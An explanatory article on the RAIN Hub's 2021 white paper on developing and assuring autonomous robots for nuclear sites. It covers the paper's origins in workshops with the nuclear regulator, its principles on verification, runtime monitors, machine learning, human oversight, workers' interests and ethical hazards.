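# The RAIN Hub White Paper on Assuring Autonomous Systems in Hazardous Environments

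## Why the paper was written and who took part

*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* is a white paper published on 14 June 2021 by the Robotics and AI in Nuclear (RAIN) Hub, a British research consortium. Three university researchers wrote it with three staff of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's independent nuclear regulator. They wrote it for developers of robots that make their own decisions in dangerous places, to help them build machines whose safety an engineer can check and a regulator can accept. The paper opens with seven high-level recommendations, followed by a longer set of numbered principles. The authors meant it to supplement existing standards for robotics, control systems and safety-critical software, which they thought offered good practice in those fields but no guidance on autonomy. The three academics added in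 a piece for Policy@Manchester (2022) that such principles matter for winning public as well as regulatory approval.

### Robots on nuclear sites

Radiation and other hazards keep people out of many parts of a nuclear site. Where workers can go in, the risk may still be considerable and the work very slow. The researchers who applied for RAIN's funding gave these reasons for wanting robots, according to the public grant record, UKRI's *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear (RAIN)*. Robots could map radiation, inspect vessels, and cut up and sort waste. The applicants put the cost of decommissioning Britain's old nuclear facilities at about £3 billion a year, and cited an estimate by the National Nuclear Laboratory (NNL) that robotics and AI might save £11.7 billion across the state-owned sites. These figures deserve some caution because they come from a funding bid. The applicants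 also conceded that robots had so far had little impact on the industry.

The University of Manchester led the hub, which brought together ten universities, several site operators and ONR. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding agency, paid for it as one of four research hubs in a programme on robots for extreme environments. In the programme's final evaluation, *ISCF Robotics and Artificial Intelligence in Extreme Environments* (2023), Technopolis and Ipsos MORI put the government's investment at around £112.4 million. That sum covers all four hubs and many company projects, so RAIN's share was much smaller.

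### Goals, safety cases and ALARP

ONR sets goals rather than telling operators how to build a robot. The company that runs the site has to work out how to meet those goals and then show that it has done so. *ONR's Pro-innovation Approach to AI Regulation* (2024) describes this regime as technology-neutral, meaning that AI falls under the same principles as any other equipment.

The operator presents a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given activity at a given place is adequately safe. ONR inspectors explained the idea with an invented example in ONR's *Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (2018), a set of slides for the first of the workshops that led to the white paper. An operator wants to lift radioactive waste out of an old silo with a crane. Hydrogen may have collected in the waste, and a sudden release could ignite and breach the containment. The operator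 claims three independent lines of protection: passive ventilation, argon gas to make the atmosphere inert, and a programmable limit on how deep the crane's grab can dig. It grades each by how reliable it must be, using a scheme ONR suggests. Ventilation is the main protection and belongs in Class 1, where the chance of failure when needed must be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand. The programmable limit is the most complex of the three and belongs in Class 3, where a chance between one in a hundred and one in ten is enough. Even for Class 3, the operator needs evidence about the software, such as analysis of the source code and independent tests.

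The operator must ultimately show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a duty that Nuclear Engineering International, in *UK reforms nuclear regulation*, traces to the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. A risk is ALARP when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction gained. The ONR inspectors told the workshop that, in practice, operators seldom make that comparison explicitly and instead apply established standards and "relevant good practice". This is sensible for a pump or a crane, because good practice for those is already settled. Nobody had settled it for robots that make their own decisions, so an operator who wanted to use one would have had to argue much of the case from scratch.

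### Automatic, adaptive and autonomous systems

The RAIN Hub white paper distinguishes autonomous systems from automatic and adaptive ones. An automatic system responds to input in a pre-programmed way and probably has no internal model of its surroundings. An adaptive system is closely tied to its environment through feedback controllers, which engineers describe with differential equations, and keeps some measurable state where it should be. An autonomous system makes decisions that require intelligence and an understanding of the situation. It takes its environment into account but chooses according to its own priorities and goals. A thermostat is not autonomous under this definition because its response to temperature is not a decision.

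Their worked example is a robot vacuum cleaner. An automatic cleaner follows exactly the same path around the room whatever the conditions. An adaptive one could spend longer on the dirtiest patch. An autonomous one could do either, or choose not to clean at all because someone in the house is asleep or the house will be empty tomorrow. These distinctions are looser in practice, and later in the paper the authors write about "adaptive autonomous systems". The lead author, Matt Luckcuck, had also pointed out in his *Workshop Report* (2019) that an autonomous machine can choose only among the actions its designers gave it. A cleaner may recharge before it finishes the house, but it cannot give up cleaning and explore the street. Safety therefore depends on whether it picks each action only when that action is safe.

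Answering that requires verification and validation (V&V), which means checking that a system meets its stated requirements and that those requirements are right for its use. The most rigorous V&V techniques are formal methods, which use mathematics to specify a system and prove properties of it. The authors saw autonomy as both a difficulty and an opportunity for V&V, since engineers can examine how a program makes decisions that a person used to make.

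### Two workshops in Manchester

RAIN organised the first workshop, held on 11 September 2018, with ONR, the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, and an academic network on the V&V of autonomous systems. In the opening slides, RAIN Hub's *Workshop on the Future of Nuclear Robotics Safety Cases* (2018), the organisers argued that the main difficulty was now understanding the certification process and collecting the right evidence for it, rather than building robots. They added that the workshop was timely because some systems were close to deployment and ONR was keen to be involved early. ONR already supported RAIN's work through the hub's steering committee. At the end of their talk, its inspectors backed the research because robots could reduce the risk to workers, but insisted that any robot would have to be demonstrably safe. They said a framework for demonstrating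 this already existed.

The second workshop, on 12 April 2019, got down to particular machines. Luckcuck and Michael Fisher, then both at the University of Liverpool, organised it, and ONR sent six participants. Four organisations each brought a case study:

- Sally Forbes of the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) presented MASCOT, a pair of robot arms that copy the movements of a second pair worked by an operator. UKAEA used it to maintain the inside of the JET fusion reactor at Culham when the reactor was off but still too radioactive for people.
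- Howard Chapman of NNL described a laser cutter on a robot arm. The operator could choose where a cut began and ended and leave the path between to the system. The laser would fire only when it pointed at a reinforced backplate.
- Andy Melia of Sellafield Ltd described another laser cutter, designed to cut contaminated waste on a rotating table and transfer the pieces to a drum. A "fuse curtain" would remove the power if the beam left the safe area.
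- Andrew Wallwork of the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) presented a robot arm inside a glovebox, a sealed container for handling dangerous material. An operator controlled it entirely from a distance.

Groups discussed the hazards of each machine in its current form, then imagined it under autonomous control. The safeguards they discussed were mostly physical, such as interlocks, strong walls and ways of cutting the power. Luckcuck reported that most operators assumed software would fail and rested no safety claims on it. This was stricter than ONR's silo example from the year before, in which a modest safety claim rested on a programmable device. It also left no room for autonomy, since an autonomous robot relies largely on software to make its choices.

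Luckcuck also reported that people in the industry believed operators did not want autonomy and ONR would not readily permit it, and that this seemed to have stalled even semi-autonomous systems until very recently. The report doesn't count how many people held these views, so it is better evidence of general opinion than of any organisation's policy. Pritchard, Asgari and Farrell (2019), in *Review of Regulatory Issues of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, found that ONR's goal-setting rules did not appear to be hindering deployment. ONR later complained that some stakeholders had preconceived ideas of what a regulator would accept, which could lead to overly conservative thinking. In 2023, however, Technopolis and Ipsos MORI still listed regulatory barriers among the reasons for slow adoption. On balance, the trouble in 2019 seems to have come less from the rules than from what people expected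 of them, and a document co-written by the regulator's staff was a reasonable way to address that.

Another worry was that robots might break down. Someone may then have to go in to repair or retrieve the machine, facing the danger the robot was meant to keep people away from, and the failure may have made the area more dangerous. A robot arm can also hit harder than a person, but the builders of existing containment had human strength in mind. Changes in the surroundings could also cause failures. For example, heat and force can warp the inside of JET, so an autonomous MASCOT that planned its movements from an outdated map might drive its arms into the wall.

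Several principles in the white paper go back to that day. One suggestion was to work out which parts of a system matter most for safety and apply the strongest V&V there. Engineers call this a mixed-criticality approach, but "criticality" already has a meaning in nuclear work, where it concerns chain reactions, so the white paper mostly refers to a component's importance to safety. Another suggestion was to begin with decision support, in which the software recommends an action and a person carries it out. That would test the software's model of the task at low risk, though Luckcuck noted that workers who resented the system might not describe their task to it fully. Participants also wanted remote control kept as a backup for a fully autonomous robot. The white paper includes this principle and adds that the remote-control link must itself be adequately safe.

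### From discussion to draft

On the University of Liverpool (2019) workshop page, the organisers listed as one outcome the idea that a RAIN "principles" document would be useful. They also listed that the benefits of autonomy in the nuclear sector still needed justifying.

*Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck and Farrell, 2020) describes the gap that such a document would fill. Luckcuck and Farrell wrote that both workshops had revealed the lack of a standard good practice for developing robotic or autonomous systems in a way that allows robust verification. ONR had not yet produced guidance specific to autonomous systems, and its general guides were too descriptive to use directly as a mathematical specification. The first version of the text dates from September 2019, within months of the second workshop. By July 2020, Luckcuck and Farrell were drafting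 guidelines with ONR and planned to open them to wider consultation.

Luckcuck led the collaboration for RAIN, and the hub's safety case working group continued it with ONR throughout 2020. In its Year 3 report, the RAIN Hub said it wanted the regulator's involvement to result in recommendations that would lead developers to produce evidence in a form ONR could accept.

### Authors and formal status

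The white paper has six authors. Luckcuck was at Maynooth University in Ireland when it was published, but he did most of the work while employed by the universities of Liverpool and Manchester. Fisher and Louise Dennis belonged to the Autonomy and Verification Group at Manchester. Steve Frost, Andy White and Doug Styles worked for ONR in Bootle. Frost held a senior post there, listed in the IET's *Robotic systems and innovative technologies in the nuclear industry* as Superintending Nuclear Inspector. The authors thank Vince Page and Xiaowei Huang for expert advice, and Xingyu Zhao, Başak Saraç-Lesavre and Nick Hawes for reviewing early versions.

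No author came from a site operator or a robot manufacturer. Industry's documented role was to supply the case studies and debate them, which Wallwork of AWE, quoted in the RAIN Hub's Year 2 report, called "invaluable" for getting the relevant people together. ONR staff helped write the text. The paper is therefore better placed to reflect what a regulator wants than what it would cost an operator to provide it.

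ONR co-authored the white paper, but RAIN published it, under a UKRI grant, and it is not ONR guidance. ONR's 2024 policy document refers operators to its safety and security assessment principles and their supporting documents for guidance. It lists RAIN among the projects in which ONR took part and credits the hub with improving operators' understanding of how to structure safety arguments, but it does not mention the white paper. ONR had commissioned a separate study, *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), for advice on whether its own regulation suited AI. The final version of that study is dated twelve days before the white paper. UKRI's grant record lists the white paper under "citation in other policy documents" but does not name a document that cites it.

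The RAIN Hub White Paper could still have influence in a less formal way. It describes itself as adding to "emerging good practice", and operators normally rely on good practice when they argue that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An operator could cite the paper in a safety case, though an inspector could still find the argument weak.

The authors meant "white paper" in the sense that Luckcuck (2022) gave in *Developing Guidelines for Autonomous Systems in Hazardous Environments*, slides for a workshop that March: a report or guide that "provides a basis for further consultation and discussion". The name can cause confusion because the British government uses it for statements of its own policy.

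## What the paper recommends on requirements, design and verification

The RAIN Hub white paper adds 42 numbered principles, in three layers, to the existing standards, which developers still have to meet. The first 15 apply to any robot in a hazardous place and deal mostly with its hardware and surroundings, including how to recover the robot and dispose of it. Another nine apply to robots under human control, and the last 18 to autonomous ones. Each layer builds on the one before, so the developer of an autonomous robot should consider all 42. None of the principles sets a numerical target, such as a maximum failure rate. That fits ONR's practice of setting goals, but developers have to work out how much evidence is enough.

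The authors summarise the paper in seven high-level recommendations:

1. Assure both the hardware and the software, and choose materials that can withstand the site's hazards.
2. Include ethical hazards, such as hidden bias, in the hazard assessment.
3. Combine several V&V methods, and use the strongest on the components that matter most.
4. Make autonomous components as transparent and verifiable as possible.
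5. Define the robot's tasks and missions clearly.
6. Check the system while it operates as well as beforehand.
7. Trace each requirement through design and development into the finished system.

### Defining tasks and tracing requirements

Engineers can verify a robot only against a statement of what it should do. The authors ask developers to describe each task at two levels. The high-level description gives the conditions assumed to hold before the task starts (preconditions) and those guaranteed to hold when it ends (postconditions). The low-level description is a procedure, such as a flowchart. Developers then verify that the software conforms to both descriptions. Each task also needs a fallback to recover from a failure or put the robot into a safe state.

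Here is how that might look for an invented robot that cuts contaminated pipes with a laser inside a sealed cell:

| Part of the definition | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | The pipe is in its clamp, the cell door is shut, nobody is inside and the ventilation is running |
| Procedure | Scan the pipe, plan the cut, check the planned path, cut, confirm that the pipe is in two pieces |
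| Postconditions | Each piece fits the waste drum, the laser is off and the arm is back in its parking position |
| Possible failures | The laser loses power, a piece slips, or the camera loses sight of the cut |
| Fallback | Turn off the laser, keep hold of the pipe, stop the arm and call an operator |

The fallback keeps hold of the pipe because a gripper without power might drop a half-cut piece, so stopping everything isn't always safe. The next task, loading the drum, would have its own preconditions, including pieces of the right size, which the cutting task guarantees. If the cutting task's definition had left out the size of the pieces, an engineer could have found the gap on paper. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a research workshop, proposes assumptions and guarantees as a basic template for specifying autonomous systems.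 One advantage is that engineers can use them to link components verified by different methods.

The developer needs a requirement that holds throughout the task, such as "the laser never fires while the door is open", because preconditions and postconditions don't cover a door that opens halfway through a cut.

A mission definition combines several tasks with the conditions on site. For a radioactive area, it would include the mission's length and the expected dose rate. Engineers can use these to estimate how long the robot's insulation, lubricants and electronics will last.

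The white paper describes traceability as crucial for organisations that have to justify using an autonomous system. In the cutting example, an engineer should be able to trace the door requirement to the part of the control software that implements it, then to the test or proof that checks it, and then to any monitor that watches for violations during operation. If the door sensor is replaced, the engineer can use the same links to find which evidence needs to be reviewed.

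Abeywickrama and colleagues (2025), including white paper co-authors Fisher and Dennis, automated part of this work in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*. Their example is an imaginary robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. When an engineer saves a change to the list of properties the robot must satisfy, a program reruns the verification tool PRISM and rewrites the matching part of the safety argument. Engineers still have to link the results of a second tool by hand.

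A person also has to check that each formula matches its requirement. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one property as a guarantee that a warning level of radiation always puts the robot into a slower "Caution" mode. But their formula requires only that the robot is at some point in Caution mode while radiation is at the warning level. A robot that reacted properly once and ignored every later warning could satisfy it. Automatic traceability would carry such a mismatch into the safety argument.

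### Ranking components and combining methods

If developers rank a robot's components by importance to safety, an idea from the 2019 workshop, they don't have to use formal methods on the whole robot. The authors apply this ranking to hardware as well as software, and to design as well as V&V. They would put a component that limits a robot's speed or force near the top, for example. In the pipe cutter, the software that decides whether the laser may fire would rank high, and the software that files the photographs would rank low. The authors leave the choice of scale to the developer and mention several that other industries use, such as safety integrity levels.

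To rank a component, an engineer must know what happens when it fails. That is difficult for AI, according to *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR. Many hazard analysis techniques need a description of how each component responds to its inputs and a list of all the ways it can fail. Engineers typically have neither for an AI component. The cautious course would be to assume that such a component is important to safety unless the design keeps it away from anything dangerous.

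The RAIN Hub white paper also recommends combining methods, because each has a different weakness. In model checking, a common formal method, a program examines every state of a mathematical model and reports whether a property holds in all of them. The check is exhaustive only for the model, which may leave out friction or a slow sensor. Physical tests are realistic, but they are slow, sometimes dangerous and never exhaustive. Simulation lies between the two. The paper suggests using formal methods early, simulation to check how the parts work together and find rare failures, and physical tests as part of the final demonstration.

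The white paper's model for this is *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, a 2016 study by Webster, Western and colleagues that a robotics journal published in 2020. A robot called BERT 2 helped a person assemble a table by passing them the table legs. It was supposed to let go only when the person's gaze, hand position and grip were right. The researchers manually built a formal model of the handover and checked it in PRISM. They also ran the robot's real code in a simulator with a simulated co-worker, and tested the handover with real people in a Bristol laboratory.

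At first the three methods gave conflicting results. Webster and colleagues used each conflict to look for mistakes in their models and in the wording of the requirements, and repeated the process until the methods agreed. This is good evidence that comparing methods exposes errors that one method alone would miss. The final agreement is weaker evidence of safety, because the researchers had adjusted the models to reach it and all three methods could still share a wrong assumption. The handover was also a narrow task, and Farrell and colleagues list larger tasks as an open problem for this approach. They add that nobody has settled how to combine the results of different methods into one defensible argument.

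Regulators seem to want a mixture of evidence too. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six regulatory and assurance bodies, where the evidence discussed included simulation, physical testing and real-world experiments.

The RAIN Hub white paper cites a 2017 study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues of 33 bugs from a robot's field test. The researchers could reproduce all but one in a low-fidelity simulation. This suggests that developers could find many software faults in a simple simulator before risking a real machine. However, reproducing a known bug is easier than discovering an unknown one, and the study covered one robot. Farrell and colleagues describe a less encouraging case, a robot arm for catching space debris. Some of its requirements appeared satisfactory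 in simulation, but tests on the physical arm revealed hardware limitations.

Verification tools can fail as well. A simulator may model friction incorrectly, or a model may have too many states for the computer to search. The RAIN Hub White Paper advises developers to consider the consequences of such failures and, where the stakes are high, to compare results from more than one tool.

### Governors, monitors and barriers

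Checks before deployment depend on assumptions about the site, and some of these will turn out to be wrong. The RAIN Hub White Paper therefore recommends further checks while the robot is working. A runtime monitor compares the robot's behaviour with its specification. If the two differ, the monitor can record the problem, alert someone or intervene. Intervening is called runtime enforcement. A monitor can also detect changes in the surroundings that make the robot's map out of date. Workshop participants saw this danger for an autonomous MASCOT inside the JET reactor.

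The monitor has to be simpler and easier to analyse than the component it watches; otherwise, the developer has only added a second thing to verify. The authors suggest running it on separate hardware, so that one fault cannot disable both. Their advice becomes firmer as the risk rises. Developers "could" use verifiably correct monitors for robots in general, but they "should" use them if an autonomous robot contains machine learning or another unpredictable component.

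A governor sits between an opaque component and the rest of the system. In the paper's example, a machine-learning classifier should never control a robot's motors directly. It passes its output to the governor, which checks it before the robot moves.

Abeywickrama and colleagues designed a very similar governor, called a safety wrapper, for their inspection robot. It intercepts commands and compares each radiation reading with two thresholds. Below the first, the robot patrols at full speed. Above the first, it slows down, and above the second, it stops and waits for someone to retrieve it. They used a model checker to confirm that the wrapper can never get stuck and that its behaviour is predictable. The model had only 209 states, so a governor can be small.

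One drawback of this design is that the robot stops where it has just measured dangerous radiation, so a worker may have to go in and fetch it. The wrapper also ignores the operator's commands in both more cautious modes, which is hard to reconcile with the white paper's advice to keep remote control as a backup. The evidence so far covers only a model, and the team left the runtime monitors to future work.

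Software can also create a logical barrier, a line that the robot may not cross, some distance in front of a physical wall. This makes it less likely that the robot will hit the wall and get stuck there. To decide where the line should go, an engineer needs the robot's stopping distance:

*d = vt + v² / 2a*

Here *v* is the speed, *t* is the time between crossing the line and the brakes taking effect, and *a* is the deceleration. With illustrative values of 1 metre per second for speed, 0.3 seconds for reaction time and 2 metres per second squared for deceleration, the robot travels 0.3 metres before it starts to brake and 0.25 metres while braking, or 0.55 metres in all. At twice the speed it needs 1.6 metres, nearly three times as far, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If dust on the floor halved the deceleration, the slower robot would need 0.8 metres instead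 of 0.55. The engineer should therefore assume the robot's top speed and the worst floor, and add a margin for errors in the robot's estimate of its position.

### Machine learning

The authors argue that ease of verification should be a key factor in choosing a technique for autonomy, as it should be in choosing a programming language for a safety-critical system. They expect agent-based programs to be easier to verify formally than machine learning. An agent has a set of possible actions, each with a condition, such as "retreat if the dose is above the limit". A model checker can go through the combinations of conditions and confirm that the agent never chooses an unsafe action.

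Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, give another reason to care how a program makes decisions. A regulator may need to know why a system did something as well as what it did. A car that speeds because it stored the wrong speed limit has a different problem from one that speeds to avoid a crash. When an agent has explicit goals and beliefs, investigators can look there for the reason it acted.

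This approach has a gap because the model checker examines the agent's decisions but not the information behind them, which often comes from a neural network. A fully verified agent can still drive into a wall if its camera software reports a clear path. The authors accept that some robots will need such networks, but say developers should use opaque methods only where necessary.

When a developer does use a neural network, the authors ask for evidence of its worst-case error rate and its robustness. Robustness means that two images that look the same to a person should get the same label, so changing a few pixels shouldn't make the network label a red traffic light as green. A common formal version requires every image within a small mathematical distance of a given image to get the same label. Proving this is useful, but the proof covers only images close to the ones the engineers chose,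 and the label those images share can still be wrong.

Researchers have made progress on such proofs. Farrell and colleagues describe a range of verification tools and a regular competition, VNN-COMP, that compares them on shared benchmarks. They also describe "shields", which constrain a learning system during training and use so that it provably respects certain safety rules. But in 2026 they still listed two challenges, the size of the networks and the narrow range of properties that the tools can express. Some requirements are hard to express at all. For example, "avoid collisions with pedestrians" requires a definition of what a pedestrian looks like. In 2025 Abeywickrama and colleagues left learning components to future work. Adelard judged it very unlikely that anyone could build enough confidence in an AI component by itself, so the operator would have to justify the wider system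 around it. That supports the white paper's emphasis on architecture, since a governor is useful even when nobody can verify the network.

The authors are strictest about online learning, in which a system keeps changing its behaviour after deployment. They say developers should avoid it unless it is "absolutely necessary". Adelard agrees, because the operator would have to show that every possible future change was safe, which is infeasible in most cases. Planned updates are also a problem, because retraining a model to fix one error can create others in apparently unrelated places, so engineers may have to repeat much of their testing.

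### Failures that monitors miss

The RAIN Hub White Paper argues that runtime monitors can make unpredictable components acceptable. The component can produce unexpected solutions while the monitor keeps it within safe limits. This works only if engineers can specify unsafe behaviour and the monitor can detect it. Unsafe speeds, forces and positions meet both conditions, but recognition errors often don't. For example, a sorting robot's camera software might mistake a highly radioactive object for a mildly radioactive one. The arm would then put the object in the wrong drum without breaking any limit, because the classification, the arm's speed and the drum are all permitted.

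Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), also written for ONR, describes such failures as "plausible but wrong" and classes them as undetectable by conventional monitors. They may go unnoticed until they affect other plant systems. If a failure would significantly affect safety, Adelard rates the risk as medium when monitors can detect the failure and high when they can't. The difficulty is partly inherent, because an operator who had a conventional program that always worked out the right answer could use it instead of the AI.

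Other monitors also have weaknesses. Some use the AI component's own confidence score, but Adelard warns against treating that score as a probability. Others check for unfamiliar inputs, but they usually depend on the same training data as the component, so they can fail on the same inputs.

One option is to make safety depend less on the AI being correct. If the robot works in a closed cell where none of its possible actions can cause harm, a wrong answer is tolerable. Adelard points out that this would be equally true of a random number generator, so the operator must still show that the AI is worth having before claiming that the risk is ALARP. A safe state also limits the consequences of a failure, but something has to trigger it, and stopping the sorting robot after it has put waste in the wrong drum doesn't correct the error.

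Another response is to add a second, simpler model that can veto the first. Adelard suggests using a decision tree or a set of rules to check a neural network's output. For the sorting robot, a rule might forbid it from putting anything above a certain dose rate in the drum for mildly radioactive waste. The rule would catch the camera's mistake because it uses a separate radiation sensor, whereas a second model trained on the same pictures might repeat the mistake. The checker therefore needs independent information as well as a simpler design, a condition the white paper does not state explicitly.

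Sometimes the operator can check the AI's answer before acting on it, for example by testing a planned sequence of movements on a simulated copy of the robot. The AI can then fail often without causing harm, provided the simulation catches the bad plans.

Operators can also limit where and how they use the AI. They might improve the lighting so that the camera captures only conditions the AI was trained for, or restrict the system to adjusting one valve within fixed limits. Such restrictions make the system easier to monitor, but overly tight ones remove the reason for using AI. Adelard recommends developing and trying out assurance techniques on systems with limited control before attempting fully autonomous ones.

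## What the paper recommends on human oversight and workers

### Levels of control

Restricting what an AI component may do leaves more work to people. The RAIN Hub white paper describes four ways to share that work, using definitions from a 2015 standard by the IEEE, an international engineering association. The last column shows how each applies to the invented pipe cutter.

| Form of control | Division of work | Pipe cutter example |
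|---|---|---|
| Remote control | An operator away from the robot steers it continuously and watches it directly | The operator looks through a window and moves the arm with a joystick |
| Telecontrol | An operator relies on sensors and either steers the robot or sets one small goal after another | The operator watches a camera image and marks each short cut |
| Semi-autonomy | The operator and the robot plan and carry out the task together | The operator chooses where to cut, and the robot plans the arm's path |
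| Full autonomy | The robot does the task without human intervention and adapts to conditions | The robot chooses the cuts and their order |

The first two forms count as human control. The forms overlap in practice, since a telecontrolled robot that receives small goals must plan some of its own movements. The RAIN Hub White Paper notes that no scale of autonomy is generally accepted, and tells developers to make clear which one they are using.

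The white paper also defines three human roles. A user is anyone who interacts with the robot, whether or not the site employs them. An operator gives it instructions. The responsible person has legal responsibility for it. The white paper doesn't explain how to choose the responsible person or what authority that person needs. This matters because, as Adelard warns, organisations often add a human supervisor as a "liability sink", someone who answers for AI errors that may be hard to identify or explain.

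### Handing over tasks in stages

The white paper describes a common route to autonomy that starts with a remote-controlled robot. The operator makes the key decisions at first, and the developer then transfers tasks to the software a few at a time. Engineers have less to verify at each step, and workers can gain confidence gradually. Adelard likewise suggests that a new AI system could begin by acting only on request and performing only specified tasks. Developers will probably automate the easy tasks first. Adelard warns that trust built on simple cases may be misplaced when harder ones arrive, so a good record at one stage is weak evidence that the system will perform well at the next.

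The white paper recommends that developers study how a worker currently does a task safely before automating it. The robot should first copy that method, and developers should improve on it only after showing that the copy is acceptably safe. One reason is that written procedures may leave out things workers do. Suppose that people who cut pipes by hand always stop when the saw's sound changes, because the pipe may be about to slip. A developer who read only the procedure might build a robot that cannot hear or feel the change. Familiar behaviour also helps workers notice when the robot goes wrong. Some tasks still need redesigning, however, because robots and people differ.

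The RAIN Hub white paper recommends that the robot be demonstrably as safe as a trained worker. The 2021 study for ONR sets a slightly higher standard for automated monitoring, which would have to perform at least as well as people, and probably better, to justify the change. Both comparisons need data on human reliability, which the study cautions may be scarce for some tasks.

For tasks that are highly important to safety, the RAIN Hub white paper adopts the 2019 workshop's idea of starting with decision support, as a prototype that lets developers test the software's choices. But if operators accept recommendations without checking them, frequent agreement is poor evidence that the software is right. Operators could instead record their own choice before seeing the recommendation. Adelard generally places advisory systems at the low end of its risk scale, but notes that one could pose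 a high risk if it misled operators about critical plant operations.

The RAIN Hub white paper recommends that when software takes control of a robot, developers keep the existing physical barriers, at least initially, as a final defence. It gives no test for when developers can remove a barrier.

To show that the link for the remote-control backup is adequately safe, an engineer would need to ask what happens if the signal drops or arrives late, and whether one fault could disable both the link and the autonomous software. Even with a perfect link, a slow human reaction lengthens the stopping distance. The robot in the earlier example needed 0.55 metres to stop from 1 metre per second. If an operator takes 5 seconds to notice a problem and send the stop command, the robot travels about 5.5 metres before stopping. Remote control is therefore better for recovering a stuck robot than for preventing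 a collision.

ONR's own principles also discourage reliance on quick human action. According to the 2021 study for ONR, one principle is that designers should minimise dependence on people to maintain or recover a safe state, and another is that fast-acting faults should require no human intervention for 30 minutes. The study described human oversight of machine learning as "possibly against" the first principle, though it might help build confidence in the technology. The white paper largely avoids this conflict if the robot's automatic fallback acts first and the operator provides a second line of defence.

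### Helping people notice abnormal behaviour

Operators can step in only if they know what normal behaviour looks like. Where a robot contains unpredictable software, the white paper recommends that operators, users and the responsible person understand the range of behaviour that the robot's runtime monitors allow. They can then notice departures from that range themselves.

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, proposed a design that could help. Their example is a rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. A central component receives all the rover's information, makes the decisions and records the reasons. An operator could ask why the rover went to waypoint C instead of B and learn that its sensors had detected an obstacle. An inspector could ask why it can't go to a particular spot. The software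 would try out the instruction without moving the rover and report that the spot was too close to a waste drum.

The team had not yet built the system. Its explanations would depend on the sensors, so if the camera software wrongly reported an obstacle, the explanation would repeat the mistake. The researchers suggest showing the operator an image of the supposed obstacle as a check. They also warn against giving operators so much detail that it delays a critical decision.

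### Duties to workers

The RAIN Hub white paper requires that a robot benefit the people who will use or operate it. Following a European Commission expert group, it gives priority to automating tasks that could harm workers physically, mentally or ethically, even if this costs more. A site might therefore choose an expensive robot for dismantling contaminated equipment over a cheap one for a dull but safe inspection. The ALARP principle also requires a site to spend money on safety, but only until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The white paper sets no such limit on the extra cost of automating harmful tasks.

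Developers should consult front-line workers throughout development about which tasks would be most useful to delegate. The finished system should be trustworthy and adequately safe "in the eyes of those workers", as well as acceptable to the regulator. The authors don't say what should happen if the regulator accepts a robot and the workers don't. Luckcuck and colleagues mention one practical way to consult people, from earlier research in which they presented 16 stakeholders with scenarios from safety-critical nuclear work and asked them what they would want to know.

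Developers should also use human factors assessments or user studies to show that users are competent with a new remote-controlled system and confident in it. They need to check both because confident users may still make mistakes, and competent users may avoid a robot they distrust.

Studying workers and maintaining robots both involve collecting data. Records of remote-control sessions can show how people do a task safely and later help to validate an autonomous version. The white paper requires such monitoring to be transparent and to have the workers' informed consent. Developers must also be able to show that it has not become surveillance, which is difficult because even a log of motor wear could reveal when an operator took breaks. Consent may mean little if workers fear the consequences of refusing. The paper sets no rules on who may see the data or how long a site may keep it, so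 developers would have to agree on these rules with the workforce.

### Ethical hazards

Surveillance is one example of what the RAIN Hub White Paper calls an ethical hazard, a potential source of harm to psychological, social or environmental well-being. The paper takes the term from the first edition of BS 8611, the British Standards Institution's guide to ethical robot design (*Robots and robotic devices*, 2016), but doesn't insist that developers follow BS 8611 itself.

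The RAIN Hub white paper summarises the standard's process. Developers first work with users, other stakeholders and the public to identify the ethical principles that matter for the robot. They then look for hazards and judge the risk from each, considering how often and how severely people will be exposed. The standard's list includes deception, loss of privacy, loss of trust, unemployment and the dehumanisation of users. Developers should repeat the analysis if the mission, the people or the equipment changes.

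The RAIN Hub White Paper gives the example of hidden bias in the data used to train a machine-learning component. It doesn't specify the bias, but software that recommends which workers should operate a robot could, for instance, learn to pass over older workers if supervisors rarely chose them in the past. An ordinary safety monitor would not catch this. The White Paper recommends that developers look for such bias early because it is also hard to remove after deployment.

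Ethical hazards can also become safety hazards when they change how people use the robot. For example, operators who no longer trust the robot may ignore a genuine warning.

BSI withdrew the 2016 edition on 27 March 2023. The current edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), keeps the broad idea of ethical hazards and also treats physical hazards as having ethical implications. BSI revised one table and two clauses to help readers identify ethical risks. The white paper's list of hazards comes from Clause 5, one of the revised clauses, so developers should check that list against the new edition.

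### Working near a robot

The white paper's strictest rule is that users and operators may be near a robot only after someone has demonstrated that it "cannot harm them under any circumstance, including failures". The rule applies to both human-controlled and autonomous robots, but the paper does not define how close counts as near.

Taken literally, the rule is stricter than ALARP, which accepts some remaining risk. It also requires more than any method in the white paper can provide, given the limits of physical tests and formal proofs.

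An engineer can sometimes make a narrower claim, such as that a robot is too light and slow to injure anyone by hitting them. A 2-kilogram crawler moving at 0.1 metres per second has a kinetic energy of 0.01 joules, compared with 50 joules for a 100-kilogram robot at 1 metre per second. Because the limit comes from the machine's mass and motors, it can hold even if the software fails. But someone could trip over the crawler or pick up contamination from it. Switching off a large robot removes most of the danger from movement, although a raised arm might still fall.

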